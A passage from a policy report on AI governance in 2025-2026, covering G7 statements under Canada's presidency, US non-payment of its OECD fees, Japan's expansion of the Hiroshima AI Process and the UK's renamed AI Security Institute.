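In 2024 the G7 had an action plan for "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" in the workplace. The leaders at Kananaskis instead wrote of "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI", and "safe" appears in their statement only in the name of the 2024 plan. They used "risks" once, about developing countries that might miss out on the technology, and mostly described AI's possible harms as "negative externalities", an economics term for costs that fall on other people. In *Canada wants to be the world's government AI lab*, written for the Canadian business publication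 The Logic on the day of the statement, Hemmadi (2025) called it "far lighter on regulatory talk" than earlier ones.

Most of the agenda fitted JD Vance's call in Paris to talk about opportunity. The statement is about growth, energy supply and national security. Like the later energy plan, it avoids climate change, a contentious subject for Washington. Agreeing on two joint texts on AI was an achievement in a year when the United States stepped back from AI governance.

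Yet the United States did not get its way on everything. In the Kananaskis statement, G7 leaders cited the UN's Global Digital Compact and promised to raise the share of women in the AI workforce, a promise their ministers repeated in Montreal. The US administration accepted these passages, though it had objected to mentions of diversity elsewhere. Canada evidently had some room to bargain, so the lack of any new commitment on advanced AI is harder to excuse as a concession needed to get the United States to sign.

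Canada may also not have wanted such a commitment. Its own bill to regulate AI died in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued, and the government later dropped the idea of one general law in favour of narrower ones, according to *Canada's AI Playbook*, by the Council on Foreign Relations. Hemmadi connects the G7 programmes with the Carney government's hope that AI would make federal departments more productive. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summed up the year's work by praising "concrete tools to help businesses compete", according to The Quantum Insider's *Canada, G7 Advance Quantum, AI and Digital Infrastructure Cooperation in Montréal Talks* (2025). He gave an economic reason for the agenda and did not mention a need to satisfy Washington.

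The charge that Canada surrendered is too strong, because only the negotiating drafts could show whether it asked for more on risk and then backed down. Most likely, Canada and the United States both wanted to talk about AI adoption, which made agreement easy. Either way, Canada did not use its control of the agenda as chair to strengthen the Hiroshima Process Code of Conduct in the first year of US retrenchment.

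### Carney's case for the middle powers

Carney gave a fuller account of Canada's foreign policy at Davos on 20 January 2026, three weeks after the presidency ended. In the transcript, published as the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2026* (2026), he argues that the world is going through "a rupture, not a transition". He says that great powers now use tariffs, finance and supply chains to coerce others, and that a smaller country negotiating alone with one of them negotiates from weakness. But he also warns that if every country tries to become self-sufficient, all will be poorer. He therefore argues that middle powers should share the cost of independence and form different coalitions for different problems, an approach he calls "variable geometry".

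On AI, Carney said that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the giant companies that own most of the world's computing capacity). He did not mention the G7 here, though a sentence earlier he had said that Canada was building buyers' clubs for critical minerals "anchored in the G7". Carney, the G7's most recent chair, thus still saw it as a base for cooperation on minerals but looked to a looser group for AI.

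Canada had begun to build that group before the speech. Carney and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced an agreement on AI the weekend before Kananaskis, Global News reported. On 8 December 2025, the day the Montreal meeting opened, Canada and Germany announced a Digital Alliance. They had already decided that its first product would be a declaration on AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025). The two governments signed that declaration in Munich on 14 February 2026, less than four weeks after Davos, but they had planned it before the speech.

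The Munich declaration is a statement of intent that covers secure computing capacity, research, commercial use and skills. The two ministers also launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, which aims to reduce dependence on foreign technology, and they want other trusted partners to join (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). AI Governance Tracker, an online database, also lists a joint statement by Canada and Finland on sovereign technology and AI.

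Canada's AI agreements were mainly with European partners. At Davos, Carney spoke of trade talks with India, Thailand, the Philippines and the regional bloc ASEAN, and of a strategic partnership with China, but he did not connect any of them with AI. South Korea worked with Canada on AI through G7 meetings, attending in Montreal as a guest and supporting the energy plan.

These agreements do not replace the G7's earlier work. The Hiroshima Process provides guidance on how AI developers should behave, whereas the German partnership mostly helps Canadian and German companies compete with those developers. By November 2026 the two governments were supporting the Canadian developer Cohere after its merger with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Ministers still discussed common standards as an aim, including in Berlin that month, according to *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's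 international AI partnerships* (2026), by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada.

Even the industrial goal looks distant. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, told the Council on Foreign Relations that Canada did not want to rely on American hyperscalers. But the Council points out that Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, and the Canadian government only C$2 billion to computing. Sharing the cost with Germany narrows that gap a little but gives neither country Washington's leverage over American developers.

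Canada returned to AI risk in 2026, mostly outside the G7. With Germany, it invested in LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio that works on AI systems designed to be safe from the start. On 18 September, Solomon convened a meeting of like-minded ministers on AI safety, and three days later Carney signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN. In October, Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their May 2024 partnership on AI safety, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). Their institutes will exchange information on the most advanced models and explore testing them together, which goes well beyond anything in the Kananaskis or Montreal texts. Some of the most sensitive information will pass through the Five Eyes, an intelligence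 partnership that also includes the United States.

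## US funding and political pressure on the OECD, 2025 to 2026

In Montreal in December 2025, the United States and the other G7 members encouraged the OECD to write guidance on the Hiroshima reports. But US budget records list no payment to the OECD in the fiscal year that had ended ten weeks earlier. The G7's reporting framework therefore depended on an organisation whose largest member had apparently stopped paying its fee. Republicans in Congress were also attacking the OECD over tax, and a prominent conservative think tank had called for the United States to leave it.

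### How the OECD gets its money

All OECD members pay towards the core budget, known as Part I. The OECD sets assessed contributions based partly on the size of each member's economy, and members can add voluntary ones. Its Council approves the work programme and budget for two years at a time. The Council also sets the total that members owe after counting the organisation's other income, according to the OECD's financial statements.

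The most widely reported figures, from July 2025, appear in Financial News' *US Leaving International Organizations One After Another... Pulling Out of OECD Too?* (2025), a South Korean article that retells a Financial Times report. It puts the OECD's 2025 budget at €235 million and the American share at about 18 percent. That makes the US fee roughly €42 million.

The €235 million is probably only the core budget. According to the OECD's *Secretary-General's Report to Ministers 2019* (2019), the full budget that year was €386 million, of which the core budget, known as Part I, made up 53 percent, or about €205 million. Voluntary contributions, mostly from government bodies in member countries, added about half as much again to the full budget. If those proportions still held in 2025, the OECD had around €665 million to spend from all sources, and the American fee was about 6 percent of it.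 This rough estimate leaves out anything the United States pays beyond its core fee, but it suggests that the 18 percent figure, taken alone, exaggerates how much the OECD depends on Washington.

The OECD's description of its funding does not divide the money by subject or name the donors to AI projects, so it is unclear which money pays for the work on AI. Core funding seems suited to permanent work, such as maintaining the AI Principles and serving the committees that discuss them. Voluntary contributions often support separate projects like the reporting framework, which the OECD built at the G7's request. This division is a guess based on how the budget is organised, and the OECD may well combine the two sources.

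The only other visible sources of funding are Italy's support for the framework, which may not have been financial, and the €20,000 a year that each new GPAI member pays. Ten new members would together bring in less than 0.5% of what the United States owes.

### What the president requested, Congress enacted and the State Department paid

The president requests money for US membership fees, Congress appropriates it, and the State Department pays the organisations. Most of these fees come from one budget line, Contributions to International Organizations (CIO). It covers US treaty obligations to 44 organisations, according to *Analysis of the Administration's FY27 International Affairs Budget Request* (2026) by USGLC, a Washington coalition that campaigns for spending on diplomacy and aid. The US fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2025 began in October 2024.

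| Fiscal year | President's request for the CIO account | House proposal | Enacted by Congress | Paid from the account | Payment shown to the OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | – | $1.37 billion | $758 million | None |
| 2026 | $263.8 million | $310.2 million | $1.39 billion | $247 million by 1 March 2026 | None by 1 March 2026 |
| 2027 | $292.4 million | Part of $799.7 million that also covers UN peacekeeping | Stopgap until 11 December 2026, largely at 2026 levels | No figure yet | No figure yet |

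The OECD went unpaid in 2025 even though the administration had enough money to pay its fee. Congress originally provided $1.54 billion for the account and took back $202 million in July 2025. The administration still had $616 million left in the account at the end of September, according to the State Department's *Congressional Budget Justification* for fiscal 2027, and $521 million of it then expired. The OECD's fee was roughly $50 million at that year's exchange rates, about a tenth of the amount that expired.

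In May 2025 the administration's budget request for fiscal 2026 included nothing for the OECD. It asked for 81 percent less for the Contributions to International Organizations (CIO) account than Congress had provided for 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of State, Foreign Operations, and Related Programs* (2025). The organisations omitted from the request could still receive money. Any further funding would depend on the review of international organisations that Trump had ordered in February, and the president could also transfer funds from a proposed America First Opportunity Fund, a flexible pool for foreign policy priorities.

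The House Appropriations Committee was only slightly more generous, approving a bill on 23 July with $310.2 million for the account. According to Financial News, the committee said in its accompanying report that it did not support OECD activities that target American taxpayers by pushing for higher tax rates, a higher minimum corporate tax, and digital taxes. In the passage Financial News quotes, the committee objects only to the tax work, although Financial News presented this as an attempt to end all OECD funding. Committee reports explain bills and guide officials but do not have the force of law.

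Congress did not adopt the committee's figure. It funded the government at 2025 levels from November, then in February 2026 passed a full-year Act with support from both parties. The Act provided $1.39 billion for the CIO account, more than five times what Trump had requested. This gave the State Department ample money to pay the OECD, but the previous year had shown that funding the whole account does not ensure that every organisation gets its fee.

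In April 2026 the administration again asked for a cut of 79 percent, to $292.4 million. The State Department gave priority to seven organisations that it said "directly advance U.S. national security, economic interests, and global stability". They are the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's civil aviation, maritime and telecommunication agencies, NATO, NATO's Parliamentary Assembly, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The OECD is not among them, and its line in the table of requests is blank. The department gives no reason, and the chapter's text does not mention the OECD.

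In *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, Stricker (2026) wrote in October that two nonproliferation agencies on the priority list were reportedly receiving limited American funding. The OECD's omission from the request is a sign of low priority, but inclusion would not have guaranteed payment.

The House passed its bill for fiscal 2027 on 15 July 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026) puts the bill's combined funding for the Contributions to International Organizations (CIO) account and UN peacekeeping at $799.7 million, nearly three times the president's request but 70 percent less than Congress had provided for 2026. The bill would give nothing to the UN's regular budget and ban payments to the World Health Organization. On 2 September, before the Senate had passed a version, Trump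 signed a stopgap law that continues funding largely at 2026 levels until 11 December.

The House bill would also set aside money for the America First Opportunity Fund, which the House Appropriations Committee describes as letting the secretary of state respond quickly to "unforeseen opportunities". The administration wants permission to pay membership fees from the fund as well. The secretary could then pay the OECD without a separate line in the budget, but the payment would depend each year on the secretary's decision.

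### Did the United States pay for 2025 and 2026?

The best evidence is a table in the State Department's 2027 budget request, which shows payments to 30 organisations in fiscal 2025 but none to the OECD. The payments range down to $16,000 for the International Seed Testing Association, and they include $28.5 million for the World Trade Organization, whose rules the administration was widely flouting. Fiscal 2025 began in October 2024, so the table should also include any payment the Biden administration made in its last months.

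The department labels these figures as estimates, so they may not record money actually sent. They can be checked against receipts at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2025) records $44.3 million and €29.1 million received from the United States in 2025, which together come very close to the $78.2 million in the State Department's table. One match does not prove the whole column right, but it makes the blank beside the OECD hard to explain except as non-payment.

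The 2026 column is less informative because it counts payments only up to 1 March 2026, when just four organisations had received money: the UN itself, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Labour Organization and the Organization of American States. The OECD has an asterisk, meaning officials had not yet decided its share. NATO has the same mark, so this was not a decision against the OECD in particular. The World Health Organization and the International Cotton Advisory Committee, both of which the United States was leaving, have a dash instead, so officials had evidently kept open the possibility of paying the OECD.

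The United States had therefore very probably paid neither its 2025 nor its 2026 fee by the beginning of March 2026. No public record shows whether it has paid either since then. The Center for Global Development's *The US Is Staying in Most International Organizations, but Slashing Support* pointed out in January 2026 that the State Department had stopped updating its fuller reports on such payments after those for 2023, so the lack of a later record is only weak evidence that the fees remain unpaid. If the United States did pay during the summer, next year's budget request may be the first clear sign.

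The American administration treated its OECD fees as something to review case by case. In contrast, Global Affairs Canada's *Canada's assessed contribution to Organisation for Economic Co-Operation and Development* describes Canada's annual payment as "a legally binding obligation of membership". Canada recorded a contribution of C$22.0 million to the OECD in March 2026.

### The tax dispute

The American dispute with the OECD was mainly about tax. In 2021, by Financial News' count, 143 countries agreed under the OECD's leadership that large companies should pay at least 15 percent tax wherever they have their headquarters. Since 2013 the organisation had also led talks on how to tax digital companies in countries where they have customers but no offices. Several governments, including France's, had already introduced their own digital taxes of 2 or 3 percent. Google, Apple and Amazon stood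 to pay more under these plans. Google and Amazon still filed reports under the OECD's AI framework in 2025, so the tax dispute did not stop them from working with the organisation.

After Trump rejected the minimum tax deal on his first day in office, his administration put pressure on the governments behind it. A clause in the 2025 budget bill would have raised taxes on the US income of businesses and investors from countries whose taxes Washington considered discriminatory. In June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from part of the minimum tax, and the United States dropped the clause. That month Trump also broke off trade talks with Canada, the G7's chair, over its planned digital tax, and Canada abandoned the tax.

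Governments that feared for their companies and trade made these concessions. Unpaid OECD fees played no visible part. The concessions did not satisfy the House committee, which published its criticism of the OECD's tax work a month later.

Cogan argues more broadly that the administration withholds money until organisations drop programmes it dislikes. The OECD case only partly supports this. The United States apparently did not pay, and its grievance was well known, but no official document connects the two. The State Department's table also shows no 2025 payment to the International Labour Organization or the World Meteorological Organization, neither of which was leading talks on corporate tax. The administration may have left the OECD out because of tax, or it may have wanted to spend less on international bodies in general.

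If the aim was to punish the OECD for its tax work, withholding the core fee was a crude way to do it. All members pay into the core budget, and the Council decides how to spend it, so a missing American payment does not reduce funding for tax work alone. It could also affect AI work that Washington had not complained about.

### Membership without a clear commitment

Before the 2024 election, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, published *Project 2025*, a plan for a second Trump administration. It recommended that the United States end its support for the OECD and withdraw from it. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, responded to the House committee's criticism in July 2025 by calling the United States "an important founding member". He also argued that the organisation lets market democracies set standards together.

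The administration did not take Heritage's advice. On 7 January 2026, after a review he had ordered eleven months earlier, Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, but the OECD was not among them. The Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, found that most of the 66 were small and some were offices within the UN. About two thirds were not among the 160 organisations that the United States had reported funding in 2023. The center calculated that all the withdrawals so far, including those from the World Health Organization and UNESCO, covered about 4 percent of American spending on international organisations in 2023, or less than 1 percent without those two. IDDRI, a French policy institute, also gives 4 percent for withdrawals up to January 2026.

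Cuts in payments did far more damage than withdrawals. Excluding NATO, US commitments to the ten organisations that received the most in fiscal year 2023 fell from about $11.1 billion that year to $4.3 billion in 2025. The Center for Global Development concluded that the United States "still wants to play, but won't pay". It does not discuss the OECD by name, but the description fits. The OECD kept its largest member because it was not on the list of 66, but that did not restore the US fee.

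After the January list, the administration also left a leading European anti-corruption body in late September 2026, as ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026) reported. The OECD has some protection from a sudden departure because its treaty requires twelve months' notice.

The OECD's annual ministerial meetings in 2025 and 2026 both ended with a statement by the chair, who can issue one without getting every government to accept each sentence. What these statements say about AI therefore has the chair's authority but does not commit the United States or any other member. This makes the 2026 statement weaker evidence of American support than the Montreal declaration of December 2025, which the United States agreed to.

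A dispute over trade, climate or tax can stop members from adopting a joint text even when they hold much the same view of AI, so a chair's statement does not prove an American veto. The AI Principles and the reporting framework stay in place without ministers' approval each year. Disagreement would affect new commitments more, because the OECD's rules require mutual agreement for a formal recommendation.

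### What happened to the AI programme

The OECD kept up its visible work on AI in 2025, publishing the first Hiroshima reports and an analysis of them. It revised the reporting questionnaire in 2026 and opened the new version in June. By then, at least one full US fiscal year had passed without a recorded American payment to the OECD. GPAI also remained merged with the OECD.

There is no documented case of the OECD cutting an AI post, reducing an AI budget line or dropping an AI project because of missing US money. That is some reassurance, but financial trouble would be slow to affect output because the OECD budgets two years at a time and staff can finish current projects with money already in hand. A shortage would probably first appear as unfilled vacancies or proposals that never reach the work programme, which outsiders seldom see.

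The framework's unchecked answers and yes-or-no questions were part of its original design, so the missing fee did not cause them either. But a shortage of money could make these faults harder to fix, because someone with technical knowledge would have to read the roughly 500 pages of reports from the first round, question companies and follow up on doubtful claims.

If the United States owes €42 million of a €235 million core budget, the other members could replace its share by paying about 22 percent more. Canada would pay up to C$5 million more a year. A rich country could afford this, but a permanent change to the scale of fees would need the agreement of the Council, where the United States still has a vote. Governments may also be reluctant to cover a bill that Washington could settle at any time, because doing so would make it easier for Washington never to pay.

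The United States owes 22 percent of the FAO's fees and China owes 15 percent, but in 2025 the two paid almost the same amount, and only China had paid in full. China is not a member of the OECD, so it cannot gain influence there by paying while the United States holds back money. Any replacement funding has to come mainly from governments that already work with the United States on AI, such as those of Japan, Canada and European countries.

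Voluntary contributions are the easiest way for governments to provide funding. A government can pay for an AI project without reopening the scale of fees, and can choose one that suits its priorities. That would protect the reporting framework as long as someone wanted to sponsor it, but work without a sponsor would still compete for a smaller core budget. OECD staff may not take instructions from any one government, but a donor can still influence the programme by choosing which projects to fund.

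## Japan widens the Hiroshima Process, 2025 to March 2026

Japan's formal authority over the Hiroshima Process ended with its G7 presidency in December 2023, and its next presidency, by the usual rotation, comes in 2030. Its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which is responsible for telecommunications, has kept the Process going mostly outside the G7. The ministry convenes the Friends Group of supporting governments and, since February 2025, a parallel Partners' Community of companies and other organisations. Japan can invite new members to both groups without the American consent that a G7 statement needs. It also helps fund OECD work through voluntary contributions.

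### Members and partners

| Date | Governments in the Friends Group (including the EU) | Organisations in the Partners' Community |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | – |
| February 2025 | 55 | 16 |
| October 2025 | 58 | 26 |
| November 2025 | 59 | 30 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 38 |
| August 2026 | 70 | No figure |

The October 2025 member list in the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, includes all 27 EU member states, eight Southeast Asian countries and every OECD member except Switzerland, which joined by November. Since then Japan has had to find new members outside the OECD, and Peru is one of the seven governments that joined before March 2026.

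The United States was on the October list, nine months after Trump's return, and it still appeared in a ministry briefing of 2 December. India was also a member, but China and Brazil were not. Governments join by supporting the "spirit" of the Hiroshima Process and take on no duties, so American membership is weak evidence of American support. Still, an administration that objected to the Process could easily have asked Japan to take the United States off the list.

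Membership in the Partners' Community involves just as little commitment. Partners have no financial or other obligations, according to the December briefing, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025). The ministry launched the community on 28 February 2025, at the end of the Friends Group's first in-person meeting. The ministry's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* says the community's two main aims are to help member governments put the Process into practice and to get more AI companies to file public reports with the OECD. The sixteen founders included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, the OECD and the World Bank. Anthropic, Adobe, the UN Development Programme and seven others had joined by October.

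### New Delhi, Tokyo and the Action Plan

India hosted the fourth global AI summit in February 2026, and Japan used it to promote the Process. On 17 February the ministry, the OECD, Microsoft and the Indian technology company Infosys held a 55-minute public discussion in New Delhi. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, the speakers considered how voluntary reporting could complement national policies and help them converge on safety and rights. Infosys became a partner between November and March. On 19 February, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the summit by video that Japan would host a ministerial meeting of the Friends Group in March, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March*.

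That meeting took place in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. It drew 190 people, including representatives of 32 partners, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026). Only 34 of the 66 member governments came, down from about 40 of 55 at the first meeting a year earlier.

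Nine governments sent someone of ministerial rank: Japan, Cambodia, Finland, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Norway, Peru and Switzerland. Japan was the only G7 member to do so. The ministry's account of the first meeting lists the G7 among those present, which suggests that an American official attended less than six weeks after Trump took office. Its account of the second meeting doesn't name every government present, so it is unclear whether the United States took part.

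The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced its Action Plan at the close. Members agreed to work for a year, "on a voluntary basis", on projects led by volunteers. They did not promise money or new laws, and they set no target for the number of companies filing reports. Half of the plan is about governance, mainly workshops, seminars and information sharing. The other half is about using AI, and includes an AI Academy in Japan, run by the ministry and the World Bank, to train people from member countries.

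Singapore made one of the most concrete offers. Its media and technology regulator will compare ASEAN's AI guide with the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, hold a workshop on the safety and performance of chatbots, and lead a session on the risks of AI agents. Thailand will hold a second workshop with the OECD, Japan and the British foreign office to test a toolkit that helps governments apply the OECD's AI Principles. SaferAI, a European nonprofit, promised a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from the most advanced systems, the plan's only project on that subject.

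Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt are the only governments leading projects. Canada and France take part through the centres in Montreal and Paris that support GPAI experts, and Britain takes part through the Thai workshop. The United States, Germany, Italy and the EU have no listed role. In one project, the Japanese ministry, the Singaporean regulator and Fayston Preparatory School, the South Korean school that filed a report in the first round, study how different governance frameworks fit together. Letting anyone willing to help lead a project kept the plan moving, but few governments volunteered.

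The American companies mostly described what they were already doing. Anthropic listed its published safety policy, evaluation results and economic data. Google made two general commitments in one sentence, one of them to documents such as model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits. Adobe was more specific, proposing a seminar with Sony, Nikon, Canon and Microsoft in late 2026 on labelling the origin of images. OpenAI co-leads the work on sharing knowledge about the uses of AI but gave no details, and Amazon has no leading role.

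Some work followed in April, when the ministry's assistant vice-minister for international affairs visited the Asian Productivity Organization, an intergovernmental body in Tokyo, to continue their collaboration on one of the listed projects, a programme of podcasts, panels and internships (APO (2026)).

### Japanese money and staff

Japan pays for most of this itself, and it costs very little. For the fiscal year that began in April 2026, its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications budgeted ¥410 million (under $3 million) for the Hiroshima Process and related rule-making, ¥10 million less than the year before. Of this, ¥280 million covers the Friends Group meetings, the GPAI centre in Tokyo, and separate work on data flows and internet governance. The other ¥130 million goes to the OECD.

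Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes its OECD payment with the Japanese term it uses elsewhere for voluntary contributions. The payment is less than 2 percent of what the United States owes the OECD's core budget each year. The ministry recorded the same amount, ¥130 million, for fiscal 2025, so it did not give more once the American fee apparently went unpaid. Other Japanese ministries may have given more, but Japan itself connects this budget line with the Hiroshima Process.

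The amounts are also small by the standards of Japan's own AI policy. The government budgeted ¥502.7 billion for AI in fiscal 2026 and assigned ¥1.1 billion of it, about 0.2 percent, to AI governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. For fiscal 2027, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has requested ¥370 million for its multilateral AI work, about a third more than the ¥280 million in fiscal 2026. The money would pay for a fourth in-person Friends Group meeting, the AI Academy and projects at the Tokyo centre. The same request includes ¥9.86 billion, roughly 27 times as much, for a new programme to help Japanese companies develop and sell AI in the Indo-Pacific.

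The Tokyo centre gives Japan a more lasting place in the OECD's work. Japan proposed it while chairing GPAI in 2023, and it opened in July 2024 at NICT, a state research institute for communications technology. It was the third GPAI expert support centre and the first in Asia. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Establishment of the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024) describes the centre's role as operational and administrative support for GPAI experts, including on projects that promote the Hiroshima Process. The centre's head, Yuko Harayama, joined the OECD in 2010 as deputy director for science, technology and industry, according to NICT's *Overview of GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center*.

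In May 2025 the centre held a two-day workshop for more than 170 people from 41 countries. According to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2025), 41 percent came from Asia, 26 percent from Europe, 13 percent from North America and 12 percent from Africa. Participants discussed AI that works in many languages and cultures, open-source models, the use of AI in poorer countries, and ways to make governance frameworks compatible. The Tokyo, Paris and Montreal centres then started a joint project on multicultural AI, and the Tokyo centre also worked with OECD staff on a survey of AI agents. This research is useful to the OECD while funding is uncertain, but little of it concerns the conduct of large developers.

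Japan also holds posts in the OECD's AI bodies, but it shares their leadership with other Asian countries. When the bodies met in Paris in November 2025, members re-elected the ministry's special negotiator as a vice-chair of the working party on AI governance and to GPAI's steering group. The negotiator urged the OECD to make allowances for small firms and to present the published reports more clearly. South Korea and Singapore won the two GPAI co-chair posts for 2026, and the South Korean co-chair also chairs the working party.

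Relations between Japan's and the OECD's leaders are good. In May 2026, Takaichi and the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, agreed on a plan to cooperate on economic security, including trustworthy AI and supply chains for semiconductors and critical minerals (Jiji Press, *Japan to Expand Economic Security Cooperation with OECD*, 2026).

### Why a voluntary scheme suits Japan's AI law

Japan's parliament passed the country's first general AI law in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. The law promotes AI development and use and relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily, with no fines for developers that do not. This continued the government's earlier approach. A timeline by CSIS (2025) lists government principles and guidelines on AI from 2019 onwards, including guidelines for business issued in April 2024 and revised in March 2025. The ministry now plans to revise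 those guidelines again based on how the law is working.

Japan's government treats the Hiroshima work as part of the same policy. The Cabinet Office's *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, a summary of AI budget requests made in view of the new law, lists the Friends Group meeting under international cooperation.

An international reporting scheme suits a law of this kind because it gives officials information they have little power to demand. Many of the most capable models used in Japan come from American companies. A Japanese ministry can read what OpenAI or Google has told the OECD about testing and incidents without writing its own disclosure rule or enforcing one abroad. Japanese companies also benefit because they can show one report to customers in several countries. Experts at the Tokyo workshop wanted frameworks to be compatible, also to spare companies extra work.

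Japan also has a commercial motive. In her message to the March meeting (*The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*), Takaichi (2026) called AI a cornerstone of Japan's growth strategy and said that the country was promoting investment in "trustworthy AI". If foreign buyers value the qualities that the Process promotes, Japanese suppliers may find it easier to compete with larger American and Chinese ones. This motive makes Japan a more dependable sponsor because it holds whoever is US president. It also helps to explain why half of the Action Plan is about deployment.

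The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American nonprofit that trains policy specialists, belongs to the Partners' Community. In a June 2025 statement, reproduced in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, it praised the first company reports and urged G7 leaders to turn the voluntary Hiroshima principles into enforceable law. Japan is badly placed to lead such a change because it has just chosen a voluntary approach at home.

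### How far Japanese influence reaches

Japan has been good at keeping American developers involved once they have joined. By November 2025, all six of the large American companies that had filed reports also belonged to the Partners' Community. Meta and xAI had done neither, so the community brought together companies that were already willing to take part.

The Partners' Community has attracted few new reports. Of the ten organisations that joined between February and October 2025, only Anthropic had a report on the OECD's website in November, and it had pledged to file before the community existed. Some of the ten, such as the UN Development Programme, are not AI companies, but Adobe, Oracle's Japanese arm and the security firm Palo Alto Networks could have filed. From November to the following spring, the Friends Group gained seven governments and the Partners' Community eight organisations,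 while the number of published reports rose from 24 to 25. Companies may have been waiting for the shorter questionnaire that the OECD was about to test. Even so, there is no public evidence that a large American developer has filed a report, or changed how it tests its models, because Japan asked it to.

When the Friends Group began in 2024, GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the dark side of AI* reported that David Boling of the consultancy Eurasia Group called the Process a "rather incremental" attempt at global regulation that showed Japan's wish to influence how countries regulate AI. Japan has had more success with governments than with companies, and India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt have all joined. Some of these governments also work through the UN, and a country can support the Hiroshima Process and still want the UN to set the main rules. Japan itself supports the UN's work.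 *AI Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that 145 countries, including China, Brazil and the whole G7, co-sponsored a UN resolution on building AI capacity in July 2024, about twice the Friends Group's membership two years later.

Brazil attended the March meeting as an observer but did not join the group. Japan's foreign ministry had invited AI officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries to Japan from 14 to 20 March, so the Brazilians may have attended because they were already in the country. China was still absent from the lists published in late 2025, and there is no sign that Japan tried to recruit it.

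The newer members have so far gained mostly training and contacts. None of the 24 organisations that had filed reports by November 2025 was based in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. A country's companies become eligible to file when it signs up to the OECD's AI Principles, not when it joins the Friends Group. At workshops in Thailand, OECD staff ask Southeast Asian officials how those principles would work in their countries, and these discussions may eventually persuade more governments to sign.

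## The UK turns to model testing and the EU to binding law, 2025 to 2026

Japan could pay for meetings and invite governments to join the Hiroshima Process, but it could not compel American developers to provide information. The United Kingdom and the European Union had more leverage. The UK ran a government laboratory that tests the most advanced models, and the EU had passed a law that carries fines. Both had helped write the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, but from 2025 they focused mostly on work that neither the G7 nor the OECD runs.

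### Britain's institute changes its name

On 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Britain had set up the institute in 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would work alongside the national security community and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise.

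Some experts saw this as a retreat. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported their concern that Britain was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". The timing was convenient for relations with Washington. But the risks Kyle listed overlap with those in the Hiroshima Code, which also asks developers to test whether their models can help with weapons or offensive hacking. Britain dropped bias, the subject most likely to annoy the Trump administration, and kept several on which the two governments could still work together.

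In 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, roughly thirty times what Japan's communications ministry spends on the Hiroshima Process. Its staff can check a developer's claim about a model by testing the model. But the institute has relied on developers for access, so it has to stay on good terms with them.

Britain tied some of this work to the United States. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy that included cooperation between their AI institutes. In December, American officials suspended work on the deal over wider trade complaints. Similar bargaining had already affected the OECD's tax work.

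### The testing network after San Diego

The British institute also works with other governments through an international network of AI testing bodies, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with the United States as chair. Its members are the EU and nine countries: Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and every G7 member except Germany and Italy, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). Kenya and Singapore belong to neither the G7 nor the OECD. The network is still small, but its members mostly compare test methods, which requires less political agreement than writing a joint declaration.

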